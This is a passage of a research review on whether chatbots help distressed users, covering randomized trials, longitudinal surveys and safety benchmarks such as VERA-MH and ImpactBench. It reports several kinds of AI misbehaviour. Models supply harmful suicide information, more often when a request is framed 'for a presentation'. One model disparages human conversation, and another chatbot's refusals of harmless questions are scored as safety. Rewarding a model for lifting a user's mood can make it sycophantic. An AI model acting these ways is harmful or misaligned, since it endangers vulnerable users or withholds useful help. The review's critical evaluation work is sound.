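Reframing, or offering a new perspective, may help only once the person is ready for it. Nils and Rimé suggest that comfort fits best straight after an event, when people cling to their first judgment of it, and that reframing becomes more useful later. Their experiment doesn't support this order, because reframing worked within minutes of watching a film, but the events in the film had happened to somebody else. Batenburg and Das's experiment used personal events, but almost half had happened about two years earlier or more. Neither experiment tested reframing on a recent upsetting event in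 the person's own life, such as losing a promotion that afternoon.

The case for reappraisal also weakens as the danger increases. The technology workers had moderate stress, and none of the reframing experiments involved people in a suicidal crisis. A reply that presents the lost promotion as an opportunity could sound dismissive to someone who has just written that nothing matters any more. For that part of the message, the helpline studies are a better guide, though they are mostly correlational. They support responding warmly and working out with the person what to do next, including who else could help tonight.

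People in distress often ask for something other than what helps them recover. Nils and Rimé report that people mostly share bad experiences to get comfort, support and validation, and seldom to find another way of looking at them. When Kumar and colleagues surveyed 148 students, many preferred a friend-like AI or an ordinary chatbot to a coach-like one for discussing a personal problem, though preferences varied with their well-being and trust in AI. These users may leave a chatbot that reframes everything before it can help them, but comfort alone may not reduce their distress. A chatbot could ask whether the person wants to talk about what happened or think about what to do, but none of these experiments tested whether asking this improves recovery.

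## Trials that followed users over time

Longer randomized trials can show whether a conversation still matters two weeks later, which most experiments on single replies can't because they measure feelings within minutes. In these trials, chatbots often improved people's mood briefly, but general-purpose and companion chatbots rarely did more for loneliness or well-being than the comparison activity. Apps built for mental health have done better, but they were compared with people on waiting lists, which is the easiest comparison to beat.

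### What the comparison group changes

Imagine that researchers give a chatbot to 100 people who have just lost a promotion, and that six weeks later these people feel better. Much of the improvement would have happened anyway, because the disappointment fades and because people tend to join such studies when they feel unusually bad. A rough way to break down the change is:

change = time + attention + conversation + style

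Time stands for everything that would have happened without the study. Attention is the effect of taking part, such as expecting to benefit or stopping once a day to think about one's feelings. Conversation is the effect of exchanging messages with a chatbot at all, and style is the effect of how this particular chatbot replies. Real effects don't add up so neatly, but each type of comparison group removes different parts of the sum:

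| Comparison group | What a difference between the groups may reflect |
|---|---|
| Waitlist (people who get the product later) | Attention, conversation and style |
| Journal or word games | Conversation and style |
| Chatbot conversation on a neutral topic | The topic, and the replies it leads to |
| Another version of the same chatbot | Style |
| Human partner | Anything that differs between a person and a chatbot |

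What a finding of no difference means also depends on the comparison. An app that does no better than a waitlist probably didn't help, but if two kinds of chatbot conversation have the same results, both may have helped, or neither.

### Apps compared with a waitlist

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks about the user's mood, talks it over and suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal or paying someone a compliment. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to wait.

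By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waitlist (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among app users, whose resilience and sense of belonging also improved more. The groups didn't differ in negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues point out that the students weren't a clinical sample and used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week.

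Eight of the eleven main results showed a statistically significant benefit, with p-values between 0.013 and 0.040, but none remains significant after a standard correction for testing many outcomes (the Benjamini-Hochberg method). Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The app also encourages users to contact other people, so the fall in loneliness may come more from those contacts than from anything Sunnie wrote.

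The best-known trial in people with clinical symptoms tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for treatment. In this 2025 study by Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either used Therabot for four weeks or were put on a waitlist. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group, and the difference was large for depression (d above 0.8). These participants had more room to improve than the Flourish students, and Therabot's developers had trained it on therapy-style conversations. But because the comparison group was on a waitlist, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from Therabot's replies and how much from getting any help at all. Staff also monitored the conversations, which doesn't happen when someone uses ChatGPT on their own.

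### A supportive chatbot, a stranger and a journal

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li and colleagues compared three daily activities among 296 first-semester university students over two weeks. Some students chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Others texted a randomly chosen first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

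Only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students felt less negative after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after writing a daily journal sentence, but those who talked to Sam ended up no less lonely than those who journaled.

In the transcripts, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of empathy in its messages doesn't explain the result. But students were more likely to return empathy when their partner was a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can also care for someone else. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how much support each student gave. A fellow student also differs from a chatbot in other ways. For example, they might become a friend or attend the same lecture.

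First-year students are surrounded by potential friends, so the result may not apply to people with few chances to meet anyone. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could be more valuable for isolated older adults.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) used a control activity with even less emotional content. They assigned 183 American adults to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. A simple comparison of two groups this small would often miss an effect below about 0.4 standard deviations, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

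Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships. This measure counted helpful and harmful impacts alike and relied on participants' own judgment of how Replika had affected them. The researchers didn't control how humanlike participants found the chatbot, so they can't tell whether that perception caused the impact.

### Personal advice compared with a chat about hobbies

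In the largest of these trials, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults each had a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a personal health, work or relationship issue, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said the same, because GPT-4o tends to make suggestions even when the subject is gardening or football. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had acted on the advice. These are self-reports, and some participants may have wanted to seem cooperative.

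Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than the control group, partly because talking about hobbies had given the control group a short-lived boost. At follow-up, the difference was −0.02 on a combined score from several questionnaires, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each condition had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, so advice didn't seem to harm a vulnerable minority more than small talk did.

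People who had followed the personal advice felt better than those who hadn't. But the same was true of people who had followed advice about their hobbies, so the content of the personal advice probably doesn't explain the difference. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to improve.

Talking to GPT-4o about a problem was no better than talking about a hobby, but the trial had no group without a conversation, so it can't show that talking about a problem was useless. The researchers had another model screen out potentially harmful advice, although GPT-4o rarely produced any. Most participants had everyday problems, so the result is weak evidence about people in crisis.

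Luettgau and colleagues also varied the chatbot's instructions. Telling it to follow principles from psychological therapy, or to give more practical advice, made no reliable difference to well-being. Giving it personal information about the user improved well-being slightly, by 0.05 at follow-up, but even these users did no better than the control group.

### A month of daily conversations

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned the topic (personal, non-personal or open) and the form of the conversation (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice). Among the 981 people in the analysis, neither topic nor form had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

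Topic did affect whom people wanted to talk to. In an August 2026 analysis of the same trial, Shi and colleagues looked at whether participants would choose an AI, a human, or both for discussing personal issues.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
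| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People's preferences therefore changed when their conversations with ChatGPT could turn personal, but not from daily use alone. Even after a month of personal conversations, far more people would choose a human than an AI.

The groups already differed before the trial started, which random assignment should have made unlikely. This is possibly because the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, leaving out those who skipped too many sessions or surveys. If personal topics put off people who disliked confiding in an AI, those who stayed would have been keener on it from the start. Shi and colleagues still found the difference after adjusting for initial preferences, but that adjustment can't fully correct for the missing people.

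Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI afterwards. This correlation doesn't establish that validation caused the choice, because users who share more problems give the chatbot more feelings to validate.

In Shi and colleagues' separate five-minute experiments, people rated an AI's support more highly if they had chosen AI beforehand. An LLM judge rated the AI's messages equally empathic either way, so the higher ratings came from the users, not from better replies. One conversation also influenced the next choice. Of those assigned to an AI, 70.1% would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human.

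A chatbot that remembers its user might have stronger effects. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had the person's answers to a long survey, and a third had no information about them.

Personalization made some difference to how people shared information and responded to advice, but repeated use had more effect on how close they felt to the chatbot and how useful and competent they found it. The trial measured attitudes and disclosure but did not measure whether anyone's distress eased. In a pilot, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, a problem that matters for upset users, and the researchers had to change its instructions to prevent this.

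### One model with different styles

A trial can show which kind of reply helps only if it varies the reply while keeping the model's recognition of distress the same. Hardly any trial does this. The closest is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which varied how strongly one model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. The model was Llama 3.1 70B.

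The researchers changed the model's internal activity, as Jisun did with empathy, but used a pattern for relationship-seeking. This behavior included humor, simulated emotion, stories about the model's "life" and signs of personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted the pattern in different amounts to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and personal. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or politics.

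On 100-point scales, people found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the colder ones and felt 10.3 points more understood by them, but didn't find them more helpful. The engagement advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. People liked moderate warmth most, and typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level.

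After four weeks, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the warmer and colder versions (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects, so this is the most informative null result of all the trials. Warm versions improved mood right after a conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month.

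Attachment to the chatbot didn't fade in the same way. Users of the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. In 23% of all participants, this sadness grew over the month even as they came to like the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues see this as an early sign of dependency. But feeling sad when a conversation ends is far from addiction, and the pattern was only somewhat more common with the warmer versions, which produced about one extra case for every 23 users.

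People who discussed emotional matters with a chatbot for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. Luettgau and colleagues' participants also felt worse right after discussing a problem than after discussing a hobby. Both differences are tiny, but going over one's problems with a chatbot may take time from something more cheerful.

Because all five versions came from the same model, their ability to recognize distress was probably similar. But changing the model's internal activity could have affected that ability, and Kirk and colleagues checked only the coherence of the replies, not recognition. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues also limited differences between its agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, by giving them identical instructions on tone, but it didn't measure recognition either.

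Users may not notice a change in style. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes an exercise-coaching chatbot built with different levels of empathy. In the pilot, participants could find all three versions friendly and even empathetic, and they gave the non-empathetic one higher median ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction. The researchers therefore decided to have each participant try different versions, to reduce the effect of differences between people.

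None of these trials tested the gap between recognizing distress and acting well on it. To test it, researchers could have one model assess the message about Dana, then randomly decide whether the reply only validates the hurt or also asks about "Nothing matters any more", and check on the users over the following weeks.

### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots affect people by removing access to them. In the study, 625 regular ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI assistants in exchange for payment. A browser extension blocked the services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

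Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported more in-person contact. Mood and general well-being didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

Participants used AI mostly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A chatbot could therefore make people slightly lonelier because they no longer need to ask anybody for help, even if it never answers a distressed message badly.

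The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have expected to become more sociable without AI. More people also dropped out of the one-day group, where 74% completed the last survey of the trial period, compared with 86% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the difference in dropout.

The main results of the trials are:

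| Trial | Participants and duration | Comparison | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish (Cachia and colleagues) | 486 students, 6 weeks | Waitlist | Positive and negative feelings | Positive feelings higher (d = 0.33), no difference in negative ones |
| Therabot (Heinz and colleagues) | 210 adults with clinical symptoms, 4 weeks | Waitlist | Depression symptoms | Larger fall (d above 0.8) |
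| "Sam" (Li and colleagues) | 296 students, 2 weeks | Journal, human peer | Loneliness | No better than a journal, fell only with a peer |
| Replika (Guingrich and Graziano) | 183 adults, 3 weeks | Word games | Loneliness and social health | No significant difference |
| GPT-4o advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | 2,302 adults, one talk, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Chat about hobbies | Well-being | No difference (−0.02) |
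| ChatGPT (MIT and OpenAI) | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Other topics and voices | Loneliness, socializing, dependence, problematic use | No significant differences |
| Personalization (Akbulut and colleagues) | 992 adults, 5 days | No personalization | Attitudes and disclosure | Some differences, but repeated use mattered more |
| Relationship-seeking (Kirk and colleagues) | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks | Colder versions | Emotional health | No difference (0.00 SD) |
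| Giving up AI (Zhao and colleagues) | 625 ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | One day without AI | Loneliness | Fell by 0.10 SD more |

### People who choose companion chatbots

Observational studies follow people who decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot. They can cover a year or more and include heavy users, whom trials seldom reach. But if users of companion chatbots are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have led them to the chatbot (reverse causation). Something else, such as a divorce or a move, could also have caused both.

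Researchers can partly separate these explanations by asking the same people several times and checking which change comes first. Folk and Dunn did this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

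The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is therefore somewhat firmer than the evidence that chatbots cause loneliness, although both could happen at once. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the study as exploratory and quotes Dunn as saying that companionship from AI can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness. Even when chatbot use comes before loneliness, that doesn't prove it was the cause, since someone whose relationship is falling apart may turn to a chatbot weeks before feeling the full loneliness of the breakup.

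Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters and invented partners, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and those still using them intensively a year later had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link between intensive use and lower well-being.

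This is consistent with chatbots displacing human contact, but that contact was measured only in the second survey, at the same time as later chatbot use and well-being. So the study can't show whether people saw their friends less because they were using Character.AI, or used it because they had fewer friends to see. The links were also weak, and use at the start didn't directly predict well-being a year later.

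Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being. The word "worsen" in the title implies that the companions cause the harm, but people with few friends and serious problems have good reason both to feel bad and to look for support.

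The same caution applies to some findings from randomized trials. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used ChatGPT more than they had to did worse on loneliness and the other outcomes. The researchers assigned the topic and the voice but not the amount of extra use, so lonelier people may have talked for longer.

Some experiments on companion chatbots disagree with the more negative surveys. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as interacting with another person. Li and colleagues' students felt less negative after talking to Sam but were no less lonely two weeks later. This suggests that the surveys and the experiment can both be right, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without giving the person anyone new to talk to.

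## Whether test scores can stand in for effects on users

A trial takes weeks and hundreds of participants, while running one company's chatbot through VERA-MH, Spring Health's suicide-risk test, costs about $220. Developers therefore depend on tests, but nobody seems to have shown that users benefit more from models with higher scores. No preprint appears to compare models' scores on an emotional-support or crisis benchmark with later changes in their users. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* calls linking scores to real outcomes "an essential next step".

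### What has to hold

A score can predict an outcome only if the test conversations resemble real ones, the tested system behaves like the product people use, the judge scores replies correctly, and the behaviors that earn points actually help. A weakness at any point reduces what the score can predict. If the score is related to outcomes only through the model's behavior in real use, the correlations multiply:

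r(score, outcome) = r(score, behavior) × r(behavior, outcome)

If scores correlated at 0.7 with how models behave in real conversations, and that behavior correlated with users' outcomes at 0.28, as therapists' empathy does with their clients' outcomes, then scores would correlate with users' outcomes at about 0.20. They would explain about 4% of the variation in those outcomes. Both inputs are illustrative, but even optimistic values leave most of the variation unexplained.

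Even a strong correlation across models between test scores and user outcomes wouldn't show that the scores can stand in for effects on users. A careful company might have a high-scoring model and also show crisis banners in its app, and the banners might be what helps users. Another company that trained its model to score well would then raise its score without giving users that benefit. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) cites Goodhart's law, which here means that an evaluation stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

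The tested system also often differs from the product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports this problem, which Klem and Peters also found when they measured sycophancy.

### How VERA-MH works

In VERA-MH, one language model plays a user, and another judges the tested chatbot's responses. The May 2026 version has 100 user profiles: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Traits such as age, isolation and recent triggers vary at random. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues told them to write in their profile's style and to leave once they expected no more useful replies, and many now quit in apparent frustration.

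The judge works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about five things: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and stays within the limits of an AI. For each, the questions start with the most harmful faults. The first fault the judge finds determines the rating, either "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm", so developers can see which fault led to it. A conversation with no faults counts as best practice. The test measures safety, not whether the chatbot relieves anyone's distress.

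Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version with ten profiles. Six clinicians employed by Spring Health rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77, and an LLM judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. But when clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The LLM judge also missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category, depending on which model was used as the judge.

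The simulated users did worse than the judge. On a five-point scale, clinicians gave them an average of 3.4 for how realistically they presented their problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. The clinicians' estimate of suicide risk matched the intended level in 71.6% of ratings. When the two differed, the estimate was nearly always too low, so some users seemed to be at lower risk than intended.

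The simulated users matched their profiles on how openly they disclosed the risk only 36.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing among three levels. This is a serious weakness because a chatbot is most likely to miss users who only hint at suicide. The newer version has ten times as many profiles, but that won't help if the simulated users don't follow them.

### How ImpactBench works

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers much more than crises. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) built it by turning 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 yes-or-no criteria. Some describe behavior a model should show, such as encouraging human relationships, and others describe behavior it should avoid, such as excessive flattery. For each criterion, a language model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then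 played the user for up to six messages, with typing errors added, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behavior had occurred. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations.

The models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. In one conversation, a user felt unheard because their sister had answered their complaints about work with unsolicited advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash first explained that an AI doesn't understand people as a human does. When the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". A test that scored only the first reply would have missed the later claim.

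These percentages are not estimates of how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the simulated user is told to provoke a failure and to change tactics when the model resists. Reviewers judged the pressure significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled.

Outside experts also doubted some of the criteria. In 33 assessments, they found the example conversations an adequate test 20 times, were unsure 10 times and called them inadequate 3 times. On four criteria that several experts rated, the judge matched the majority in 83.3% of cases, but the experts' chance-corrected agreement with one another ranged from 0.12 to 0.54.

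Tests may also reward behaviors that don't help users. ImpactBench treats encouraging the user to keep interacting as harmful, and models avoided it in only 1.7% of tests. But Judd and colleagues were worried that a model became less likely to invite suicidal users to continue. Both could be right, since an invitation that keeps a suicidal person talking may annoy someone complaining about a sister. Test scores can't show which rule leaves people better off.

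### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

Experts who read simulated conversations usually find them fairly believable. ImpactBench's internal reviewers rated 81.4% of their sample somewhat or very realistic. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine practitioners rated simulated patients with substance use disorders above the midpoint of the realism scale. But individual conversations can seem plausible even if simulated users as a group behave quite differently from people.

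*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) found such differences when it compared depressed patients simulated by seven language models with people in crowd-sourced or acted conversations about depression. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human messages were still going over the problem with little reflection. The simulated patients began to move on at around the third turn and soon sounded positive. They also wrote much longer messages and varied less from one another. How the researchers set up the simulation could matter more than which model they used, so a newer model won't necessarily remove these differences.

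*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) describes a similar split in medical training, where virtual patients reproduced the clinical content of patients played by people but differed in style and emotional expression. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative, rarely became frustrated and gave more positive feedback. Those conversations were about completing tasks, so the result may not fully apply to emotional support.

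A simulated user who cheers up by the fourth message makes a model that gives weak support look good, while a real person who had lost a promotion might still be furious after the tenth. VERA-MH's frustrated users and ImpactBench's persistent ones are less likely to inflate a model's score, but their behavior also comes from instructions. A better check would be to rank several models with real users and again with simulated ones, and see whether the rankings agree.

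### When LLM judges are reliable

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three communication experts, crowdworkers and three language models rated 21 qualities, drawn from four frameworks, in 200 conversations where one person described a problem and another offered support. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers.

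The model did best where the experts agreed with one another, mostly on behavior that is visible in the text:

| Quality of the reply | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Shows understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validates emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
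| Dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini's figures are sometimes higher than the experts' own because it was compared with the median of three experts, which evens out individual quirks. The last row is worrying because dismissing somebody's feelings is among the faults a safety test most needs to catch, and the model agreed with the experts on it only slightly more than chance would predict. Kappa is unstable for rare behaviors, so the true figure may be higher, but a developer shouldn't assume that a judge that counts questions well can also recognize when a reply dismisses someone's feelings.

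The study supports checking a judge separately for each criterion, as Rein and colleagues partly did for DistressBench. If experts disagree on a criterion, it needs a clearer definition before anyone automates its scoring. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that users benefit from replies that meet the experts' standard.

### Why a satisfied user is weak evidence

If experts and LLM judges can't tell what helped, the people who received the replies might be able to. For one of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues had support seekers' own ratings of qualities such as feeling understood and validated. These matched the experts' ratings poorly (median kappa 0.11) and the crowdworkers' somewhat better (0.33). The experts may have missed what the recipients valued. Or recipients and crowdworkers may both have rated generously out of politeness, and so agreed without judging the replies well.

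Satisfaction has also predicted benefit poorly. In Batenburg and Das's experiment, ratings of a reply were almost unrelated to how people felt afterwards. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the agreeable chatbot seemed more helpful but did no more for well-being over three weeks. In everyday use, feedback also comes from a selected group, because people who felt worse may have closed the app and not returned.

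User feedback is hard to interpret. For example, a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, woke up wanting to cut themselves and wrote that after talking to Ash "I felt much better and the urge went away". Clinicians counted the same conversation as a safety failure because Ash had given no crisis resources. The user may well have been right about the immediate effect and the clinicians about the omission, but we can't tell from either judgment whether the urge returned the next week.

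### 20,000 real conversations

That comment comes from *Beyond Simulations*, an audit by Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026). Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The team tested Ash and three OpenAI models on four published sets of prompts, then examined 20,000 conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data.

The same model's results varied widely between test sets. On two of them, Ash and the OpenAI models all responded safely at least about 99% of the time. On prompts asking for harmful information about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave a harmful reply in 0.4% of cases, compared with 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. When the researchers added "This is for a presentation", Ash's rate rose to 10%, close to GPT-5's 13%. The paper's abstract gives the OpenAI models' range on the suicide and self-harm tests as 29.0% to 54.4%,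 which leaves out GPT-5's 12%.

The fourth set was the 30 suicide-related questions on which an earlier study had compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Ash answered 11% of them directly, and the OpenAI models answered 54% to 68%. Ash avoided a direct answer to 95% of the least risky questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate. It directly answered only about a quarter of the next group, which includes a question about how to help a suicidal friend. The abstract presents Ash's low rate of direct answers as a sign of safety, but a score that improves with every refusal can also favor a chatbot that withholds harmless or useful information.

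For the audit, an LLM judge read every conversation four times and flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's separate risk detector had already caught 456 of these and shown a crisis banner. Clinicians reviewed the rest and found real risk in 80. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those. The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. But the clinicians had found no risk in 264 of the 800, so three in 536 (0.56%) is a fairer estimate. Both figures are lower bounds, because no clinician read the roughly 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag. In the second half of the audit, a conversation counted as flagged only if the judge flagged it in three of four readings, instead of one, which made failures in that half less likely to be found.

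The researchers found far higher failure rates on the test sets than in real use, but the two rates measure different things. The tests covered the model alone and mostly counted dangerous or direct answers, while the audit covered the whole product, including the banner, and counted missing crisis resources. Users also rarely phrase their distress as a request for methods. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the users, the safeguards or the definition of failure.

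The audit's clearest advantage is that its users wrote things a researcher writing test prompts would be unlikely to think of. One user had invented a code of shapes and colors in which black meant thinking intensely about self-harm and red meant being about to do it. The risk detector missed the later messages that used only the code, but the model understood them and gave crisis resources. However, the audit measured only what Ash did, so it can't show what happened to users afterwards.

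### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether benchmark scores predict outcomes by randomly assigning people from one pool of users to different reply policies, meaning fixed instructions or training that determine how the same model answers. The policies would differ in benchmark score but not in how well the model recognizes distress. The researchers would use questionnaires outside the chat to measure mood, loneliness and symptoms before the trial, after a few weeks and after some months.

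The number of people needed in each of two groups is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The size of the effect, d, is in standard deviations. For a small effect of 0.2, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or about 390. Smaller effects quickly become expensive:

| Effect (d) | People per group | With 20% dropout |
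|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 79 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 490 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,960 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 7,850 |

Adjusting for each person's starting score would cut the number of people the trial needs by about half if scores before and after correlate at 0.7. But expecting an effect of 0.2 may be too optimistic, since Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health between warmer and colder replies.

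Two groups would show only whether one change in score mattered. To test the benchmark itself, the trial would need several policies with a wide range of scores, ideally including some that differ in only one behavior. Five groups of 390 make 1,950 people, slightly fewer than Kirk and colleagues recruited. If outcomes improved steadily with the score, developers would have a reason to trust the benchmark, at least for everyday distress. If only one behavior made a difference, they could give that behavior more weight in the score.

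### Harms too rare for a trial

The same method fails for suicide. Belli and colleagues cite more than 48,000 suicide deaths in the United States in 2024, or about 14 per 100,000 people. A trial would have to follow about 335,000 people per group for a year to detect a policy that halved this rate, and about 2.5 million per group to detect one that cut it by a fifth. Recruiting people at much higher risk would reduce these numbers, but even at a death rate of 1% a year, detecting a cut of a fifth would take about 35,000 people per group.

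Ethics also rules out such a trial. Researchers can't assign suicidal people to a chatbot that they expect to omit a crisis line number, and they would have to step in when a conversation showed that someone was in danger. Stepping in would protect the participants but hide the difference between the policies.

Trials can still measure outcomes more common than suicide, such as suicidal thoughts, hopelessness, or whether the person called a crisis line or told a friend. Gould and colleagues similarly compared how suicidal callers were doing by the end of a helpline call. These measures are closer to the harm than a rubric score is, though a reply that lowers hopelessness for an evening may not prevent a death.

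A simulated test is enough evidence to justify preventing the worst replies. If a chatbot explains how to tie a noose to someone who wants to die, its developers don't need a trial before stopping it. VERA-MH is useful for finding such failures before release, but much less useful for ranking two models that both avoid them.

After release, companies can audit real conversations, provided that clinicians also read a random sample of those no detector has flagged. These audits also need large samples, because if reviewers find no failures in n conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that a chatbot fails in fewer than one in 1,000 risky conversations therefore takes about 3,000 of them without a failure. OpenAI has reported that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal plans or intent in conversations with ChatGPT, so even one failure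 per 1,000 people would affect about 1,200 people a week.

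## Attempts to close the gap

Researchers have trained models to choose better support strategies or to improve a simulated user's mood, and companies have added safeguards to their chatbots. Replies usually score better after these changes. But none of the training studies measured whether distressed people felt better, and rewarding a model for improving a user's mood can make it more likely to tell people that they are in the right.

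### Training a model to choose a strategy

Training goes further than a role prompt or an assessment before the reply, because it changes the model itself. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model one good reply to imitate at each point in a conversation, but no information about which replies would have been worse. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, added that comparison in four steps:

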